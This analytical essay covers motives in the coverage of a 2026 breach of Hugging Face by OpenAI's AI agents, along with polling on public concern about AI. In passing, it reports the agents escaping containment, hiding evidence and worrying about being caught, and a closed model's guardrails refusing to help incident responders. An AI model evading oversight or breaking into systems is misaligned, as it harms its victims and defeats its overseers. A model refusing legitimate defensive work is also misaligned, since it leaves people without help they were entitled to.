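On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that people could attribute to any of these motives. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators whatever others did. According to the news agency ANI, Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would do the same, while Musk posted "Dario is right". A few days later, Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

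Praise from rivals is hard to interpret because the leading companies would welcome an agreement to slow down together whether they were sincerely frightened or wanted to freeze the market while they were ahead. A company caught in Cappos's dilemma would also ask for an agreement, because it removes the penalty for slowing down alone. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares, and an essay about the enormous power of its technology could appeal to investors.

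The commitment to evaluators is more informative than the other two proposals because Anthropic can be held to it whether or not anyone else acts. Outside evaluators working inside the company may find things that embarrass it. How much Anthropic risks depends on whether it lets them see what they ask for and publish what they find. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach left out how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and Anthropic would risk little by accepting evaluators with similar limits.

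Zuckerberg's answer deserves the same suspicion as Amodei's essay, because a company that is behind its competitors has an interest in saying that nobody needs to slow down. Critics will miss that interest if they only question the motives of people who warn of danger.

### Why a motive does not settle the matter

Even if somebody proved that Amodei wrote his essay entirely to raise Anthropic's share price, AI could still be advancing too fast for anyone to control. He also wrote in the essay that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, was starting across the industry. Whether that is true depends on what is happening inside the companies, not on his reasons for writing about it.

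A motive does affect how much a reader should rely on someone's word. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a reader gives a 20% chance that a certain model is dangerous, and that its maker would announce a danger 90% of the time if there were one and 60% of the time if there were not. The announcement is 1.5 times as likely if the danger is real, so it raises the reader's estimate to about 27%. If the company would make the announcement whether or not the danger was real, the estimate stays at 20%.

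The estimate does not fall below 20%, because an unreliable warning is not evidence against the danger. People who catch a company advertising often conclude that the danger is imaginary, but the warning would lower the estimate only if the company were more likely to give it when there was no danger. They should instead look for evidence that does not depend on the company's word, such as the patched flaw in OpenBSD or the records of the organisation that the agents broke into.

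Motives can still matter for other decisions, such as whether to trust a company to police itself. The best evidence of motives is usually what people wrote to one another when they didn't expect anyone else to read it. In emails, OpenAI's executives put the release schedule ahead of better monitoring, which suggests that the company was racing. The New York Times reported no sign in those emails of a plan to exploit an accident.

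Sacrifices are also evidence of motive. An Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, quit in September with a warning that AI could kill everyone, and reportedly left before his shares in the company had vested, which is hard to see as marketing. OpenAI also gave something up by pausing training, but its pauses came after the breach had brought in politicians and prosecutors, when carrying on might have hurt the company more. A pause before outsiders were paying attention would have been stronger evidence of the company's priorities.

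A company's actions before exposure are therefore better evidence than its actions afterwards. Investigators could establish what Cruise's employees knew on the morning after the crash and compare that with what they told regulators. For OpenAI, the important period is from 11 July, when the attack began, to 21 July, when the company admitted its part. Messages from those ten days could show when its staff realised whose agents had broken into Hugging Face, whether anyone suggested keeping quiet, and who chose the word "partner". The California subpoena and the lawsuit may eventually reveal them.

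## What do journalists, campaigners, politicians and rival firms gain from each reading?

Other parties besides OpenAI had something to gain from how people interpreted the breach of Hugging Face. News sites wanted readers, campaigners wanted support, politicians wanted votes and donations, and other technology firms wanted customers. Evidence of such an interest has to come from something other than the opinion it is supposed to explain, such as a funding record, a business model or a candid remark. Otherwise, any expression of alarm or calm would count as proof that the speaker benefits from it.

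### Journalists and bad news

The best evidence on headlines comes from Upworthy, an American website known for click-bait, which showed visitors different headlines for the same story at random and counted the clicks. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 12,448 of these experiments, the ones that met its criteria out of 22,743. They covered 53,699 headlines, seen about 205 million times, with an average click rate of 1.39%. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each additional positive word lowered it by 1.0%.

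The 2.3% is a relative increase, so it would lift a click rate of 1.39% to about 1.42%, or roughly three more clicks for every 10,000 views of the headline. That hardly matters for one story, but it could add up for a site that publishes all day. The finding is strong evidence of cause and effect, because visitors were shown competing headlines for the same story at random.

It is less certain how well the result applies to AI accidents. The experiments come from one website, and the most common negative words were "wrong", "bad" and "awful", which are not especially frightening. The study also measured what readers click on, which may differ from what editors write. Upworthy's headlines contained slightly more positive words than negative ones, even though negative words drew more clicks. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* points out that if people prefer to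 share bad news, journalists have a further reason to produce it.

Reporters who are on deadline and depend on company statements tend to stress whatever the company stressed. When Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, nobody yet knew whose agents were responsible, and the company's blog post was the main source. It said that Hugging Face had first asked a leading American AI model to help analyse the attack, but the model's guardrails got in the way because such models "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The company then switched to GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese firm Z.ai. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI to fend off autonomous* (2026) led with this detail and reported that it had received even more attention than the attack. Five days later OpenAI published its own statement about the same breach, and the headlines turned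 to rogue agents.

Journalists sometimes act against these incentives. In 2023, after the Air Force and the conference organisers contradicted its story about a drone killing its operator, Vice rewrote the story twice in one morning, and the corrected version was much less exciting.

### Campaigners and their funders

An accident gives campaigners public attention that they could not easily buy, and lets them attach an argument they have made for years to something people are already talking about. After the Uber crash in 2018, Consumer Watchdog demanded a national moratorium and republished newspaper reports under a more frightening headline. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that Nate Soares runs, has used a film in the same way. When the documentary *The AI Doc* came out, MIRI published answers to viewers' questions on X and on a website. According to Zvi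 Mowshowitz's *Movie Review*, MIRI told viewers that the danger was not hype and that the world needed a treaty.

People who sincerely feared for humanity would also use accidents to support their cause, so this does not show bad faith. But it does affect which facts they repeat, since a campaigner who wants a treaty has more reason to mention the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face than the 500 that did not.

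The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that pays for reporters to work in newsrooms, has received grants from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), one of the largest funders of AI safety research. It also publishes Transformer, whose editor, Shakeel Hashim, was among the first to read the breach as a loss of control. The centre says that its funders have no say in what its journalists write. Hashim's column doesn't show otherwise, because The Economist and several others made similar arguments without such a grant. The grants more plausibly affect the amount of coverage. A newspaper with a reporter who covers only AI will publish more about its dangers than one without, even if nobody tells the reporter what to think.

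Daniel Kokotajlo, a campaigner, spoke against his own interest when he put part of the blame for the breach on OpenAI's bad security. His nonprofit warns that AI companies in general are heading for disaster, and a claim that no company could have prevented the breach would have suited that message. His remark gave people who blame the breach on negligence a useful quotation.

### Sceptics and their audiences

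Skepticism about AI also attracts an audience. Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, a podcast and newsletter that debunks AI hype, has produced dozens of episodes on subjects such as AI art and the 1956 conference often described as the founding of the field. A show like this has a reason to pick claims that don't hold up, since those make more interesting episodes. Its presenters can reject such claims without thinking AI is harmless. In one episode, two researchers explained why even the direst estimates of AI's environmental damage leave something out.

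There is less evidence that this incentive changes what sceptics say about accidents. Nobody seems to have run the equivalent of the Upworthy experiments on sceptics' output, and a list of episodes shows a programme's purpose but doesn't show whether the incentive affects what is said on it. Reputation may matter more to sceptics than audience. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor named their newsletter after the view that the breach seemed to threaten, so it suited them to conclude that the view had survived, although anyone who sincerely held it would have said the same.

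Their admission that some of their assumptions had been wrong is more informative, because their opponents were bound to quote it. Gary Marcus, another longstanding sceptic, also had something to lose when he called the breach a wake-up call.

### Politicians, votes and AI money

An AI accident is useful to a politician if voters already distrust AI, and in a November 2026 exit poll two-thirds of American voters said it would do society more harm than good. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, who had made AI central to his re-election campaign, told Birnbaum and Allison in *Data centres to deepfakes* that "you can almost not make a better bogeyman" than robots taking over and people losing their jobs. His remark is direct evidence of the incentive because he was subject to it himself. It also went against his interest, since it could make voters wonder whether he was exploiting those fears.

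Many Democrats campaigned against the technology industry and won. Afterwards, Senator Ed Markey said that the industry's chief executives would "need to plant new forests" to supply the paper for Congress's subpoenas (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*). Markey had also demanded strict safety rules after the Uber crash eight years earlier, when the subject won far fewer votes, which suggests that his stance was not just opportunism. Much of the campaigning was about data centres, electricity bills and jobs, so the results don't show how voters judged AI accidents.

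Politicians could also gain or lose a lot of money. Two networks of super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums, fought over how strictly to regulate AI. The table combines figures from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* and Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
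|---|---|---|
| Main donors | Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Anthropic, which gave about half |
| Aim | Light federal rules | Stricter rules |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |
| Contest over Alex Bores | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

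Both companies say they are independent of these groups. The win rates are not a fair comparison, because Leading the Future gave much of its money to candidates in safe seats, and most of the candidates it backed in close races lost.

Many of the advertisements had nothing to do with AI. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) describes one for a Texas Republican that praised him as a Trump conservative and mentioned only "American technology investment". The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) describes others promising that a candidate would never let voters down or would stand up to drug companies. Alex Bores, a New York legislator who wrote the state's AI safety law, was running for Congress when Leading the Future attacked him for having worked at Palantir, which supplies software to the immigration authorities. *How Palantir and AI money is shaping the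 midterms* (Wright, 2026) notes that a co-founder of Palantir was among the network's backers. Bores replied that he had left the company over its contract with those authorities.

Voters who saw these advertisements would have learned nothing about whether AI is dangerous. The spending may have been aimed at other politicians as much as at voters. Sacha Haworth, who runs a group that campaigns against large technology firms, thought Leading the Future wanted to "intimidate" lawmakers into keeping quiet about AI safety, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. She is an opponent, so her claim alone is not conclusive. But UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, relaying a TechCrunch report, says the network focused on primaries partly because it thought spending there could shape candidates' approach to AI policy.

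It is unclear how well this worked. The attack on Bores at first raised his profile, as Weigel (2025) observed in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, but he lost in June. OpenAI's employees then protested so strongly that Brockman dropped a second donation of $25 million. In Florida, Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican candidate for governor, who later supported state AI rules that the network's donors opposed. He was going against people who had helped him, but most voters wanted more regulation and the network could not take back money it had already spent.

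David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, used the Hugging Face breach to argue against restricting American models on 19 July, two days before OpenAI admitted its part. He wrote on X that the leading closed AI companies wanted the government to eliminate their open competitors, and that there was no reason to "limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue", as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. An American model had failed to help Hugging Face, but it then emerged that American models had also carried out the attack, after OpenAI relaxed their safeguards. Sacks could not have known this when he wrote, but it is at least as strong an argument for guardrails as the failed request for help is against them.

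### Security firms and open models

Security firms sell protection, so public fear of AI attacks is good for business. They may also want work from AI companies. OpenAI (2026) said that CrowdStrike, a large security vendor, had advised it since the early days of its response to the breach. CrowdStrike therefore had a reason to stress the danger of AI agents and a reason not to embarrass OpenAI. There is no public evidence that either reason affected its advice.

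A security organisation can also play a threat down. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* (2026) described the breach as a "memorable headline" with old lessons about isolating anything that runs code, making passwords and keys expire quickly, and watching the accounts that machines use. The SANS Institute sells cybersecurity training and could have presented the breach as a new kind of danger that called for new courses. But it teaches the old lessons as well, so it probably lost little by being candid.

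The evidence is better for open models. Hugging Face built its business on hosting the open models that developers share, so it benefits when people trust them. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, has repeatedly used the breach to argue for open models. On 28 July he called it the first cyberattack by autonomous agents, "an unprecedented event", and asked OpenAI to publish complete records of what its agents had done. He also asked for $100 million worth of computing power so that developers could build defences using "the best open and closed models". *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (Jacobs, 2026) reports that the chipmaker Nvidia announced an alliance for this kind of work the next day, which included Hugging Face but not OpenAI. In August, Delangue told CNBC that engineering errors had caused the attack and that China was winning the AI race thanks to its open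 models, according to HotNews.ro's *Directorul primei companii atacate de o AI afirmă că China câștigă cursa*.

These descriptions are compatible, since ordinary engineering errors can lead to an unprecedented attack. But Delangue stressed how new the attack was when asking for an industry-wide response, and human error when praising open technology. Interests usually affect what people say in this way, by changing which true things they emphasize.

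His account of the failed request for help is important, and other companies that come under attack should plan for the same problem. But it describes one company's experience with one unnamed model. He also has less reason to mention that a model that cannot tell a defender from an attacker will help both if its guardrails are off. Anyone can download an open model and remove its guardrails.

Delangue does not always promote open models uncritically. In an interview for Observer's *Why Hugging Face CEO Clément Delangue Turned Down Half a Billion Dollars*, he admitted that Hugging Face's prediction about their importance had been "maybe a little bit too ambitious and too early". His company also told its customers about the breach before anybody else could, though customers do not like to hear that someone has broken into the platform where they store their work.

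### The Netflix documentary

In October 2026 Netflix released *AI Gone Wild*, a 27-minute film about the breach. It is part of Instadocs, a series of documentaries made quickly while people are still discussing the subject. The film features Delangue, Kokotajlo, two technology journalists and a researcher who investigated the attack, and uses AI-generated voices for the agents. Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence unikla z izolace, nabourala se do cizích systémů* quotes the film's creator, Steve Yaccino, as saying that the team wanted to show that the agents disagreed and had different strengths. He also said that the agents' exclamation marks and expressions of surprise looked like a deliberate choice by the AI. This is the weakest part of his explanation, because models pick up such expressions from human writing.

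Delangue was disappointed, and wrote on X that he had spent more than two hours with the film-makers trying to correct their mistakes and explaining that agents are technological systems, not aliens. In his view, they had put frightening people and attracting viewers first. ITHome's *为博流量渲染末日叙事，Hugging Face CEO 吐槽 Netflix《AI 失控》纪录片* largely agrees, and describes shots of evil robots between the interviews. Kevin Roose, one of the journalists, says in the film that watching the agents organise was almost like watching the birth of a cult, and that the agents had become paranoid about OpenAI catching them.

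The film is more balanced than this suggests. According to ITHome, another researcher in the film explains that the agents were borrowing dramatic language from the human writing in their training data. The reviewer in Playtech's *REVIEW „AI Gone Wild”, documentarul de pe Netflix* liked the film and took its subject to be systems that pursue their goals in unexpected ways, not machines that become conscious. But a technology reviewer is better prepared than most viewers and may have noticed a caveat that others would forget after seeing the robots. Delangue's claim about the motive remains a guess. Netflix gains from a large audience, but the film could have had the same robots and voices if Yaccino sincerely thought they conveyed what had happened.

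Delangue's list of omissions is more useful than his guess. He complained that the film did not mention the poor containment and monitoring of the agents, the closed model that had hindered his team or the open model that had helped it. *Hugging Face CEO'su, Netflix'i yapay zeka belgeselinde felaket gibi göstermekle suçladı* (2026) adds his complaints that the film did not stress that Hugging Face still lacked much information about the attack, or that companies should answer for what their agents do. If he is right about containment and monitoring, the omission is serious because it removes most of the case for negligence and leaves viewers with the loss-of-control reading.

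### Using an interest to find what is missing

Delangue has something to gain from nearly every complaint on his list. Those about the two models advertise what his company offers, and the others direct attention to OpenAI. He is still right that the containment was poor. Readers will learn more by checking whether he mentions the facts that weaken his case than by dismissing him for his motives. His published complaints leave out Hugging Face's own security. The agents got in through flaws in its systems and through exposed passwords and keys, and they gained full control of at least one server.

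A fact missing from one source can usually be found in a source with a different interest. Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had a reason to hide the other's failings. OpenAI's August report described the flaws in Hugging Face's systems, and Delangue publicly raised OpenAI's poor monitoring. Readers of a campaigner's account can check how much damage the agents did and how many took no part, while readers of a sceptic's account can check whether it mentions that agents hid evidence. TheWrap's *'The AI Doc' Review* (2026) criticises the film for interviewing the heads of AI companies without dealing with their "gigantic conflict of interest". The criticism is fair, but knowing about the conflict doesn't tell viewers whether what the executives say is true.

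This approach fails when all the parties want to leave out the same thing. OpenAI and Hugging Face disagree about open models, but both need customers to trust AI companies with their data, so neither has much reason to discuss how many similar break-ins may have gone unnoticed. Someone who doesn't depend on that trust would have to look for them, and would need access to both companies' records.

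## Do accidents change what the public believes about AI?

Most Americans were already wary of AI before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The few polls that repeated a question afterwards show little sign that the breach alone made them warier. Concern seems to have grown in September, after a researcher publicly resigned from Anthropic and the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown, but too much happened in those weeks to confidently attribute the rise to one event.

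### What Americans told pollsters

In five national polls in 2026, between 55% and 77% of respondents thought that AI was moving too fast or that companies should slow down. Hendrix (2026) gives the wording of each in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*. Four of the five are from September and October. Two other September polls also asked about slowing down, one by Reuters/Ipsos (reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*) and one by the research firm Public First for the news site Politico (reported in The Blaze's *Poll*, 2026).

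| Poll | Dates and sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economist/YouGov | 2–5 October; 1,381 registered voters | Is AI advancing too quickly or too slowly? | 71% too quickly |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September; 2,140 adults | Is AI technology in the US developing too fast, not fast enough, or at about the right pace? | 64% too fast |
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September; 1,202 adults | Should companies stop or slow down powerful AI systems until somebody can evaluate their safety, keep the current pace, or move faster? | 30% stop, 47% slow down |
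| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September; 2,051 adults | What should US companies do about the speed of AI research and development? | 12% stop, 43% slow down |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Ended 20 September; 1,277 adults | Would slowing AI development be good or bad? | 55% good, 13% bad |
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September; 2,064 adults | Should AI development pause to reduce the risks, or continue? | 48% pause, 31% continue |

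Quinnipiac and CBS asked about slowing down AI within about a week of each other, but their totals are 22 points apart. Quinnipiac asked about "powerful" systems and gave respondents a reason to stop, which was that the systems' safety had yet to be evaluated. CBS gave no reason. The difference in wording probably explains much more of the gap than any change in public opinion that week.

People who think AI is moving too quickly may still not want companies to slow down if they also believe the United States must develop AI faster than China. Most Americans held that belief, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026).

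People who say AI is developing "too fast" have different fears. The Associated Press interviewed some of its poll respondents for *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, which the Los Angeles Times carried. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, said he worried most about losing his job to self-driving trucks, though he also brought up *The Terminator*. Stephanie Stewart, a teacher in Utah who uses AI for her own work, was deeply concerned about the technology's effects on children. An accident with AI agents might not change either person's answer.

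### Why the percentages are hard to compare

In July 2023, three years before the breach, 72% of Americans preferred to slow down AI development, while 8% wanted to speed it up. Axios' *Exclusive poll* reported these figures from a YouGov survey of 1,001 people for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favours caution. Comparing the 72% with the 77% in Quinnipiac's poll or the 55% in the CBS poll doesn't reliably show whether Americans have become more or less worried, because the three pollsters asked different questions. CBS, for example, offered the current pace as an answer, and 37% chose it.

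Even a small change in the answers a poll offers can look like a change of opinion. YouGov (2026) found on 9–11 May that 71% of Americans thought AI was moving too fast. Three weeks later, YouGov (2026) asked a similar question and found that 65% thought so. "Too fast", "about right" and "too slow" add up to 100% in the first poll but only 88% in the second, so about 12% of people in the second poll must have been unsure or given no answer.

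Leaving out people without an opinion allows a fairer comparison. In the second poll, 74% of people with an opinion (65 of every 88) said "too quickly". By this measure, the share rose slightly over the three weeks, while the headline figure fell by six points. The correction is rough, because people who have to choose may split differently from people who volunteer an opinion.

The samples also differ. According to Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, AP-NORC uses a probability-based panel, which means the pollster picks people at random and invites them to join. YouGov starts with people who signed up themselves, then selects and weights them to resemble the population. Some polls cover all adults, and others only registered voters.

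### How many people fear extinction?

Wording has an even larger effect on questions about the end of humanity. The table lists six American polls from 2026, ordered by result.

| Poll | What people were responding to | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Economist/YouGov, May–June | If anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die | 22% agree |
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos, October | The growth of AI leading to human extinction | 33% see a high risk |
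| YouGov, March | A technology causing the end of the human race | 41% are concerned |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October | AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind | 62% of voters agree |
| Politico/Public First, September | AI destroying humanity | 63% see at least a moderate risk |
| Quinnipiac, September | Future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 73% are concerned |

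A newspaper could use the top row to report that few Americans fear extinction, or the bottom row to report that nearly three-quarters do. The top statement, which comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, predicts certain death, while the bottom one mentions only a potential threat, so a person could reasonably reject the first and still worry about the second. The March question, which YouGov asked before the breach, was about technology in general, so some of the 41% may have been thinking of nuclear weapons.

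The Politico figure combines the 17% of respondents who thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, the 20% who saw a significant risk and the 26% who saw a moderate one. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* sensibly warns against treating majority opinion on this subject as a good guide to reality. Polls measure how many people are afraid, and most respondents have no special knowledge of the risk.

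People seem to distinguish between an AI that can hack and one that can kill everyone. In the ABC poll reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, more than twice the share who saw a high risk of extinction. The breach of Hugging Face is much stronger evidence of the first danger than of the second, so people who had heard of it and drawn a measured conclusion would answer roughly this way. But they may have thought the same before July, and the published results include no earlier figure for comparison.

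### Questions that pollsters repeated

Only a question that pollsters asked in the same form before and after 21 July, when OpenAI admitted its part, can show a change. Our World in Data notes that long-run, comparable data on attitudes to AI are rare, and several of the best series have no reading after the breach:

- The Pew Research Center last asked on 22–28 June whether Americans were more concerned than excited about AI. About half were, as McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report.
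- Pew also has a question about pace. In February, 63% said "too quickly" and 16% were unsure, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026).
- Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares two surveys with the same core questions, but the second ended on 19 July, two days before OpenAI's admission.
- Gallup's yearly survey with Bentley University was public by 29 July, when Semafor reported it, so Gallup probably finished most or all of the interviews before the news broke.
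- AP-NORC's summary of its September poll gives no earlier figure for its question about pace.

The Economist/YouGov poll comes closest to showing whether an accident changes public opinion about AI. On 25–27 July, four days after OpenAI's admission, when the breach was still in the headlines, YouGov (2026) asked people about the pace of AI. The table shows the share who said AI was moving too quickly. The last column leaves out people who gave no opinion.

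| Dates in 2026 | All | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | All with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9–11 May | 71% | 77% | 69% | 68% | 71% |
| 29 May–1 June | 65% | 71% | 59% | 66% | 74% |
| 25–27 July | 63% | 68% | 65% | 56% | 71% |
| 2–5 October | 71% | 82% | 74% | 59% | 76% |

Between early June and late July, the share fell by two points. The margin of error for the July poll is about 3.3 points, but the margin for the difference between two polls of that size is nearly five, because chance affects both. The breach could therefore have raised concern by two or three points without the polls detecting it, though a rise of ten points would almost certainly have shown up.

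By October the share had risen eight points from July, more than chance would normally produce. But Hendrix lists the October sample as registered voters, while the July sample was of adult citizens, and it is unclear which way this difference biases the result. In YouGov's June poll, older people, who are more likely to be registered, were less likely to say the pace was about right, but AP-NORC found more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60.

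Two other repeated questions cover a longer period and show no clear rise in concern. In late September, 53% of Americans said AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 5 October, 62% of voters said AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind. CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* reports that this was roughly the same share as in August 2025. The August 2025 poll had 4,446 respondents and a margin of error of about two points, according to Newsmax's *Reuters/Ipsos Poll* (2025).

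About the same share of voters believed that AI could escape control in both Reuters/Ipsos polls, even though in the fourteen months between them AI agents had broken into real companies, researchers had resigned in alarm and company heads had asked for a slowdown. Many people open to the idea may already have accepted it by 2025. The question also allows only a yes or no, so it would miss people whose vague belief had become firm.

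In a third series, the share of Americans who think AI is having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since Reuters/Ipsos began asking in March. The rise could easily be chance, since NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Poll* gives the September poll a margin of error of three points, but reports presented it as growing concern. Both readings also came after the breach, so they don't compare opinion before and after it.

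Public opinion of AI was already getting worse for other reasons. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share who believe AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, about the same as in 2023. Among people aged 18 to 29, the share rose from 36% to 47%, and their expectations about jobs also worsened. If a poll in late 2026 shows more concern than one in 2025, part of the increase probably came before news of the breach.

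### The breach or the warnings?

In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and said publicly that AI could be on a path to wipe out humanity. The Straits Times reports that Evan Hubinger, a scientist still at Anthropic, put the chance of this happening within ten years at more than 10%. Dario Amodei called for slower progress on 12 September, and Politico's pollsters began their interviews the next day.

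Every poll in the first table came after these warnings, so the results cannot show what people had concluded from the breach alone. The only pace reading between OpenAI's admission and Coxon's resignation was taken in late July, and it was flat. But the most disturbing details became public only on 26 August, so that poll could not have captured any reaction to them.

Zvi Mowshowitz thinks concern kept accelerating after the breach and reached a tipping point when Coxon resigned. The resignation may well have affected the public more than the breach did, because Coxon stated a conclusion about the future outright. After the breach, readers had to work out for themselves what a break-in at a software company implied, and experts disagreed about that from the start. But the effects of the two events are hard to separate, because reporters who had spent the summer covering rogue agents were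 probably more willing to cover a researcher who warned about them.

The warnings reached most respondents to the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of whom said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for a slowdown and greater oversight. The published reports of these polls give no such figure for the breach, so it is hard to tell whether people knew about it and were unconcerned or had barely heard of it.

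Politico's pollsters asked Americans about company executives who say that AI could eventually destroy humanity. About half thought the executives sincerely believed it, while 26% called it a marketing strategy to make AI products seem more powerful or important, according to Cumhuriyet's *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*. The idea that AI accidents serve as publicity is popular among technology critics, but it seems to be a minority view among Americans, at least when applied to executives' warnings.

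Even after a summer of stories about autonomous agents, 52% of respondents told Quinnipiac they worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about AI agents acting on their own.

### A belief can spread without mattering much

Pollsters call the weight that people give an issue its salience. Someone who tells a pollster that AI threatens humanity may still vote entirely on the price of petrol, because AI has low salience for them. An accident can raise that salience without changing anyone's beliefs.

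In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, the pollster David Shor wrote that the salience of AI had risen as much in one week as in the whole previous year. He also reported that 64% of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could pose a threat to humanity's survival. But when asked where AI now stood among voters' concerns, he ranked it 22nd of 39, slightly below the middle of the list and about level with crime.

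In another September poll, 1,502 registered voters ranked AI even lower, putting it last of 13 issues, although half of them thought it was moving too fast (Gold, 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*). The poll was conducted for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, whom the AI industry had spent heavily to defeat. His group would have preferred a higher ranking, which makes the result more believable. The two polls' rankings are not directly comparable because they covered different lists of issues.

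Together with the flat results for repeated questions, this suggests that the events of 2026 mostly drew attention to a worry people already had. Such attention can fade within weeks even if the worry remains. Mowshowitz, who is deeply worried about AI himself, doubted that the shift in opinion would be as large after adjusting for how little most voters think about AI.

### Differences by party and country

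The clearest change in the Economist/YouGov series is the widening gap between the parties. In early June, Democrats were only five points more likely than Republicans to say that AI was advancing too quickly. The gap grew to 12 points in late July and 23 in October. Between late July and October, the share of Democrats who said this rose from 68% to 82%, while the share of Republicans rose from 56% to 59%. These figures have wider margins of error than the totals because each party is only part of the sample, but a 14-point rise is unlikely to be due to chance.

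President Trump's response to the warnings may explain some of this. He rejected calls for a slowdown in September and called warnings about AI a hoax. The Washington Post wrote that Democrats had "seized on" his resistance to regulation as a line of attack before the midterm elections. Voters often take their view of an unfamiliar subject from politicians they trust. The timing fits this explanation but does not prove it, and the gap had begun to widen by late July, before Trump rejected a slowdown.

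Democrats and Republicans disagree more about what to do about AI than about whether it is dangerous. In the CBS poll, 68% of Democrats and 41% of Republicans wanted companies to slow down or stop. In the Politico poll, 17% of Trump voters and 17% of Harris voters thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, and roughly 60% of Trump voters and 70% of Harris voters saw at least a moderate risk. The parties agree less about whether the risk of extinction is high. In ABC's poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans said it was.

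Europeans and Canadians gave answers much like those of Americans. Public First put the same questions to more than 2,000 people in each of six countries: Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Spain and the United States. irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) reports that support for a pause ranged only from 45.1% to 50.8%, and that between 55% and 65% saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. In the United States, 17% called this almost certain, compared with an average of 12% across the six countries. The publicity about Anthropic may have been heavier in the United States, or Americans may be more willing to choose an extreme answer.

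In Britain, three-quarters of adults told YouGov in December 2025, seven months before the breach, that they were concerned AI could eventually threaten humanity. YouGov polled on the subject again in September 2026, and its *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* linked the new poll to that week's warnings. This is a further hint that the warnings had more effect than the accident, though pollsters tend to ask about a subject when it is in the news.

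### The Uber crash and Three Mile Island

Earlier accidents with other technologies changed public opinion more clearly. The American Automobile Association (AAA) regularly asks Americans whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car. The share of drivers who said yes rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% in April 2018, a few weeks after an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. Among millennials, it rose from 49% to 64%. The overall share was still 71% the following January, so the effect seems to have lasted at least most of a year.

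The AAA figures look like weaker evidence once the early 2017 figure, 78%, is included. Fear had fallen by 15 points that year, more than it rose after the crash, without any comparable good news. Five days after Herzberg's death, and before the April survey, a Tesla driver also died in a crash while using the car's driver-assistance system. The safest conclusion is that fear was declining until two fatal crashes brought it back close to its earlier level.

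The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979 is closer to the breach of Hugging Face, because it frightened people without killing anyone. Part of a reactor core melted, but little radiation escaped. Polls by CBS News and the New York Times found that approval for building more nuclear plants fell from 69% in July 1977 to 46% in April 1979. Approval was 34% after the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, had recovered to 57% by 2008, and dropped to 43% in March 2011, after the accident at Fukushima.

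Support for new nuclear plants fell 23 points after Three Mile Island, far more than any change in the polls about AI. The two polls were taken nearly two years apart, so the accident may not account for the whole fall. Another possible influence is *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, which opened twelve days before the accident. The polls in the series are too far apart to show how much support had returned before Chernobyl. They do show that an accident's effect can fade, since a majority again favoured new plants in 2008, and that another accident can quickly revive it.

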